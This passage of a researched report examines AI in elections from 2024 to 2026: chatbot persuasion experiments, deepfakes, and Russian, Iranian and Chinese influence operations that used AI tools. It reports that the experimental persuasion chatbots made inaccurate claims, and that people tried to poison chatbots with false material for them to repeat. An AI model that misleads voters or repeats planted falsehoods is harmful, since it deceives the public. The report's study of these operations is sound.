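The chatbots persuaded people mainly with factual claims and evidence. When the researchers stopped them from using either, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. Stopping them from tailoring arguments to the individual made no significant difference, which is evidence against the common fear that AI wins votes by exploiting each person's psychology. Some of the chatbots' claims were wrong. Those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries,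 and accuracy did not predict how persuasive a conversation was.

The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot could shift opinions in 2024, but it doesn't show that any did so outside the study. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and the effects might not carry over to real politics (Nature Asia, 2025). A campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot. *Don't Panic Yet* cites a survey in which only 7% of people used generative AI for political news and information. Popular chatbots were also more cautious than the experimental ones. Meta's chatbot referred questions about how to vote to official sources, and Google and OpenAI restricted answers about the election late in the campaign.

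If one conversation in every hundred had switched a vote from Harris to Trump, it would have taken about 11.5 million conversations to produce Trump's winning margins in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. That is roughly 70% of the number of people who voted in those states.

### Elections in 2025 and 2026

Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, describes several changes in the year after the American election. Criminals used political deepfakes for financial scams, disinformation became more sophisticated and harder to debunk, and some political parties' conduct made matters worse. People also tried to "poison" chatbots by planting false material for them to repeat.

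He also found attempts to reduce turnout. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a deepfake news bulletin showed one candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. She won with about 63% of the vote, though the fake may have kept some of her supporters at home.

US party organisations have become more open about using deepfakes. In October 2025 the Republicans' Senate campaign committee released an advert with a deepfake of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, speaking words from his interview with Punchbowl News, an online political news outlet. The advert carried a small AI label, but a viewer who knew the video was artificial could still get a false idea of how Schumer had said the words.

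Newer experimental evidence suggests that deepfakes may matter in contests other than presidential races. In a 2026 Utah Valley University study of 632 people, described in KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*, deepfake videos swayed opinion on a ballot initiative as effectively as real footage. The initiative was fictional, so participants had no settled view of it and had not heard the other side's campaign. Voters often know almost as little about real local measures, which a few hundred votes can decide.

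## Foreign influence operations that used AI

Foreign states were impersonating Americans online long before generative AI. In 2016, staff at Russia's Internet Research Agency posed as American voters and news outlets on social media (Michigan Public, *Fake videos from Russian propagandists aim to raise tensions*, 2024). By 2024, Russia, Iran and China were all using AI for this kind of work. Russia made the most AI content about the election, according to *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. It produced text, images, audio and video, though the amount it released varied.

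### Russian bot accounts on X

On 9 July 2024 the Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a Russian "bot farm", software that creates and runs fake social media accounts. The government seized two internet domains and searched 968 accounts on X. An editor at RT, the Russian state news network, had led the software's development. In 2023 an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up a private organisation with the Kremlin's approval and money, and the organisation's members had access to the accounts.

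The operators used AI to invent the people behind the accounts, many of them supposedly American. They invented less of what the accounts posted. In three of the four examples that prosecutors published, a fake American posted a video of Vladimir Putin talking. All four examples dated from October and November 2023 and dealt mainly with the war in Ukraine. Only one, a reply to a candidate for federal office, had a link to an election.

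Eric Tucker of the Associated Press reported that the software, called Meliorator, worked only on X and that its operators also targeted at least six other countries. X had suspended many of the accounts before the announcement and then suspended the rest. The Justice Department did not say how many people the 968 accounts reached.

### Doppelganger's fake news sites

Doppelganger is a Russian network of websites, many of which imitate real news organisations, including one at washingtonpost.pm. In September 2024 the Justice Department seized 32 of its domains and alleged that three Russian organisations ran it under the direction of Putin's presidential administration. One internal planning document listed securing Russia's preferred election result as a goal. The operators attracted readers through influencers, fake profiles that posted links, and paid advertisements. They made some of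 the advertisements with AI.

OpenAI's *Operation "Doppelganger"* (2024) reports that the operators used the company's models to write short comments in five languages, translate articles from Russian into English and French, and turn articles into German Facebook posts. Most of the published content was about Ukraine. OpenAI later banned four groups of the operators' accounts.

Real users disliked the posts or ignored them. On 9GAG, a meme-sharing site, a typical post received five to ten upvotes, mostly from the operation's own accounts, and between 15 and 200 downvotes. On X, a typical post had about 1,000 shares but no likes or replies, which suggests fake accounts shared it. OpenAI placed the activity in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an influence operation spreads. Category 2 means the operators posted on several platforms but did not gain a significant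 audience on any.

Clegg reported that Meta blocked the vast majority of Doppelganger's attempts to reach Americans on its apps in October and November before any user saw them. The network remained active on X and Telegram. The domain seizures also had a limited effect. Microsoft's *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024) describes the operators moving their outlets to new addresses within days.

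### A private AI server for Russian military intelligence

On 31 December 2024 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation, and its director, Valery Korovin. The announcement, reproduced in The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Iranian Organization for Election Interference*, is the government's most specific public account of AI use in a Russian election operation. Treasury said that the centre's staff used generative AI to quickly produce false stories for at least 100 websites posing as news outlets, and that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, directed and paid for the work. A reader who checked a story might find it seemingly confirmed on another of the centre's sites.

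The centre ran its AI tools on a server it had built itself, because foreign hosting companies might have blocked it. The GRU helped pay the rent for the apartment that housed the server. Treasury also said that the centre had directed and subsidised deepfakes of candidates, but it did not identify any of them or say how many people had visited the websites.

On the same day, Treasury sanctioned the Cognitive Design Production Center, which belongs to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Treasury accused the center of planning operations to stir up tension among American voters, but did not claim that it had used AI.

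### Iran's fake news sites

The best-documented Iranian use of AI is an operation that Microsoft named Storm-2035. After Microsoft exposed some of its websites in August 2024, OpenAI found and banned the ChatGPT accounts behind them. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024), the operators generated articles for five sites, some posing as progressive and others as conservative. They also produced comments in English and Spanish for a dozen X accounts and one Instagram account, partly by asking ChatGPT to rewrite other people's comments. One X account used the hashtag #DumpKamala and another used #DumpTrump. The operators mixed in posts about fashion and beauty, perhaps to make the accounts look real.

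Most of the posts received few or no likes, shares or comments, and OpenAI found no sign of people sharing the articles on social media. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category 2. The operators seem to have wanted to appear more effective. According to OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024), one of them asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that Microsoft's exposure proved Iranian cyber operations had more impact than Russian or Chinese ones.

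The operation continued after the ban. Microsoft's *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (2024) found that the fake news sites were each still publishing about eight articles a week in October. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) reports that in 2025 the company banned a new set of accounts that operators had used to write comments for X.

Iran's best-known operation of the election relied on hacking rather than AI. Iranian hackers stole material from Trump's campaign and sent it to journalists and to people then associated with Biden's campaign.

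### Chinese-linked accounts

The Chinese network Spamouflage used OpenAI's models to study social media activity, fix computer code and write posts in four languages, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024). The posts appeared on X, Medium and Blogspot. The intelligence agencies also saw pro-China accounts using AI-generated news presenters and profile pictures in posts about drugs, immigration and abortion. But in September 2024 they judged that China was not using AI in any operation aimed at the outcome of a US election.

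In the same month, Spamouflage accounts began a campaign against Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator critical of China, and later promoted her opponent. Microsoft found virtually no genuine engagement with it. Antisemitic posts about Barry Moore, a Republican congressman, drew responses from real users. Microsoft did not say whether AI had produced either set of posts.

Another Chinese-linked group, which Microsoft calls Storm-1852, was better at finding an audience. Most of its accounts posed as conservative Trump voters. The operators replied to comments, ran polls and cut news footage into short videos, sometimes within hours of an event. Microsoft attributed the group's agility to this hands-on approach rather than to AI.

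### Russian videos staged with actors

Storm-1516, a Russian group, produced several of the most widely seen foreign fakes of the campaign. It films people telling invented stories, then spreads the videos through influencers and sham news sites. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, whose research centre first identified the group, calls it "IRA 2.0" because he believes the people behind the Internet Research Agency also run it.

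In one video an actor accused Harris of a hit-and-run in 2011. The story first appeared on the website of a San Francisco television station that did not exist. By contrast, the best-known Russian deepfake of Harris, in which a cloned voice says Trump would not "even die with dignity", had a modest audience even after an RT correspondent shared it. Microsoft published audience figures for both, and for two other fakes:

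| Fake | Audience | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harris mocks the attempts on Trump's life | Tens of thousands of views on X | Cloned voice |
| Harris supporters attack someone at a Trump rally | Millions of views | None known |
| Harris injures a girl in a hit-and-run | Millions of impressions | None known; an actor tells the story |
| A former student accuses Tim Walz of sexual assault | Nearly 5 million views on X within a day | Disputed |

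In the Walz video, a man gives the name of a real former student at the school where Walz taught. The former student told the Washington Post that he was not the person in the video and had never met Walz. Williams (2024), in *Deepfake or cheapfake?*, asked two experts how it was made. Andrew Lensen, of Victoria University in Wellington, thought it was probably a deepfake, partly because the upper and lower teeth sometimes merged. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, tested it with detection software and found no sign of AI in the face or lip movements and only slight signs in the voice. He thought an impersonator was more likely.

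The government has not said whether the Walz video used AI. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024) attributes the accusation against Walz to Russia and mentions signs of manipulation, but does not specify AI. Treasury later said that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise had manipulated a video to accuse a vice-presidential candidate, presumably Walz, but mentioned this separately from the center's use of generative AI. Of the three fakes with millions of views, the Walz video is the only one that may have used AI, and Farid's tests make that doubtful.

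Two more Russian videos appeared just before the election. On 25 October, ODNI, the FBI and CISA jointly attributed to Russia a video of someone tearing up ballots in Pennsylvania (ODNI, 2024). A week later, the same agencies attributed to Russia a video in which supposed Haitian immigrants boasted of voting repeatedly in Georgia (ODNI, 2024). Linvill said the Georgia video's style and production value immediately made him suspicious. Nobody appears to have shown that either video used AI.

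### Official and company judgements

The companies and agencies that investigated these operations reached similar conclusions. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that five covert operations had used AI to write more text with fewer language errors, but that none had risen above Category 2. In September the intelligence agencies said AI was helping to "improve and accelerate" parts of foreign operations but had not revolutionised them.

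In October, OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) reported that none of the election-related operations the company had found that year had attracted a viral audience by using its models. The case in the report with the greatest reach on social media was a hoax, in which a pro-Trump X account posted an error message, partly in Russian, saying that its ChatGPT credits had run out. Many people took this as proof of a Russian AI campaign, but the account probably originated in the United States, according to The Daily Dot.

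Microsoft concluded on 23 October that simpler techniques had so far achieved much more "impact and reach" than AI. Its view counts support the claim about reach, but it published no measurement of impact on voters. In December, Clegg wrote that covert networks on Meta's apps had made only "incremental" gains in productivity and content generation by using AI.

OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta all develop AI, so they have a commercial reason to find that it did little harm. The intelligence agencies had no such reason and reached a similar judgement, but their work was not entirely independent of the companies' because companies and government shared information about these operations.

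### Before and after AI at a Russian-linked site

The best evidence that AI gave propagandists a substantial advantage comes from DC Weekly, a fake Washington news site with ties to Russia. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the site before and after its operators adopted AI. Until September 2023 they copied articles from other outlets, mainly RT and the far-right American site The Gateway Pundit, and changed little except the name of the source. On 20 September they began using AI to rewrite articles. The date is clear because the wording suddenly became original and one of that day's articles included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

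The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, or about 94 a day. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during a busier period earlier in the year. The researchers used that period as the baseline because output had fallen in the two months before the switch, and comparing with those months would have exaggerated the increase. The site also covered a wider range of topics and wrote about guns and crime more often, even when the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

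To test persuasion, researchers randomly showed 880 American adults articles about Ukraine from before or after the switch. Both sets substantially increased agreement with the article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance. Readers found the site about equally credible in both periods, although the published figures don't rule out a difference of up to about five points on a 100-point scale.

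The increase in output is hard to credit entirely to AI. Copying an article takes very little work, so the operators could presumably have published more before the switch. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that something else may have changed at the same time, such as the operation's staff or budget. AI's contribution to the slant is clearer. The published text accidentally included instructions in which the operators asked for articles that favoured Republicans and criticised American support for Ukraine. They could now give a story from Fox News or a foreign-language Russian outlet the slant they wanted, whereas before they had to find one that already had it.

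These results are compatible with AI having added little to the operations' influence. Wack and colleagues measured how much the site published, not how many people read it. DC Weekly's main success was an invented story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, which tens of thousands of people repeated on social media, including members of Congress. The rewritten articles mainly made the site look like a real newspaper. That may have helped people believe the yacht story, but copied articles had already served that purpose, and the survey found no sign that the AI versions served it better. The data also end a year before the presidential election.

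### What the findings leave out

OpenAI can see only what people do with its own models, so its finding that operations had small audiences may not apply to the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, which ran AI on its own server. The government's most detailed allegation about AI concerns this centre, but nobody has published a figure for how many Americans read its 100 websites. The companies' and agencies' counts also exclude any operations they failed to detect.

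None of these findings measures an effect on votes. The recorded audiences for Storm-2035 and for the posts Doppelganger made with OpenAI's models were so small that a large effect from that material is very unlikely. The staged videos had audiences large enough that they could have affected votes, but they are evidence about Russian influence rather than AI.

### The unpublished post-election assessment

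Congress requires the intelligence agencies to assess foreign threats after an election. They published versions of their assessments of the 2020 and 2022 elections, but apparently not of the 2024 election. In August 2026, *Donald Trump Withholds 2024 Threat Assessment Under Law* (Turner, 2026) reported that the president was still withholding the 2024 assessment. A memo that ODNI (2024) declassified in October 2024 is sometimes relevant, but the agencies wrote it before the vote to forecast what foreign states might do after polls closed.

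*No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) cites anonymous sources who said the agencies had finished the classified assessment in 2025. According to these sources, the agencies found no evidence that a foreign adversary had successfully interfered in the presidential election, judged Russia's influence campaign, which favoured Trump, to be the most significant, and found that China had targeted specific races.

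The agencies usually use "interference" only for attacks on the technical side of voting, so "no successful interference" does not necessarily mean that no votes changed. Publishing the assessment would reveal more about what foreign states did, but it would not settle whether they changed any votes unless the agencies also judged effects on the outcome, which they did not do for 2020.

### The US offices that tracked foreign influence

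The government has since reduced its capacity to find such operations. By August 2025, CISA, the FBI and the State Department had each cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign influence, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). In March 2026, the intelligence agencies' annual report on worldwide threats omitted foreign threats to American elections for the first time in nearly a decade, according to Nextgov's *Annual intelligence assessment doesn’t address foreign threats to US elections* (2026).

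Reset Tech and Check First, which track online manipulation, found that a pro-Russian campaign called Operation Overload had made 587 pieces of content in eight months, most of them with the help of AI. Reader Supported News describes the research in *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*.

The Georgia video appeared on X on a Thursday, and by Friday ODNI, the FBI and CISA had publicly attributed it to Russia. Facebook then labeled copies of the video with the officials' findings. Because the cuts left fewer people to do this work, voters may have to wait longer for such a warning, or may not get one before they vote.
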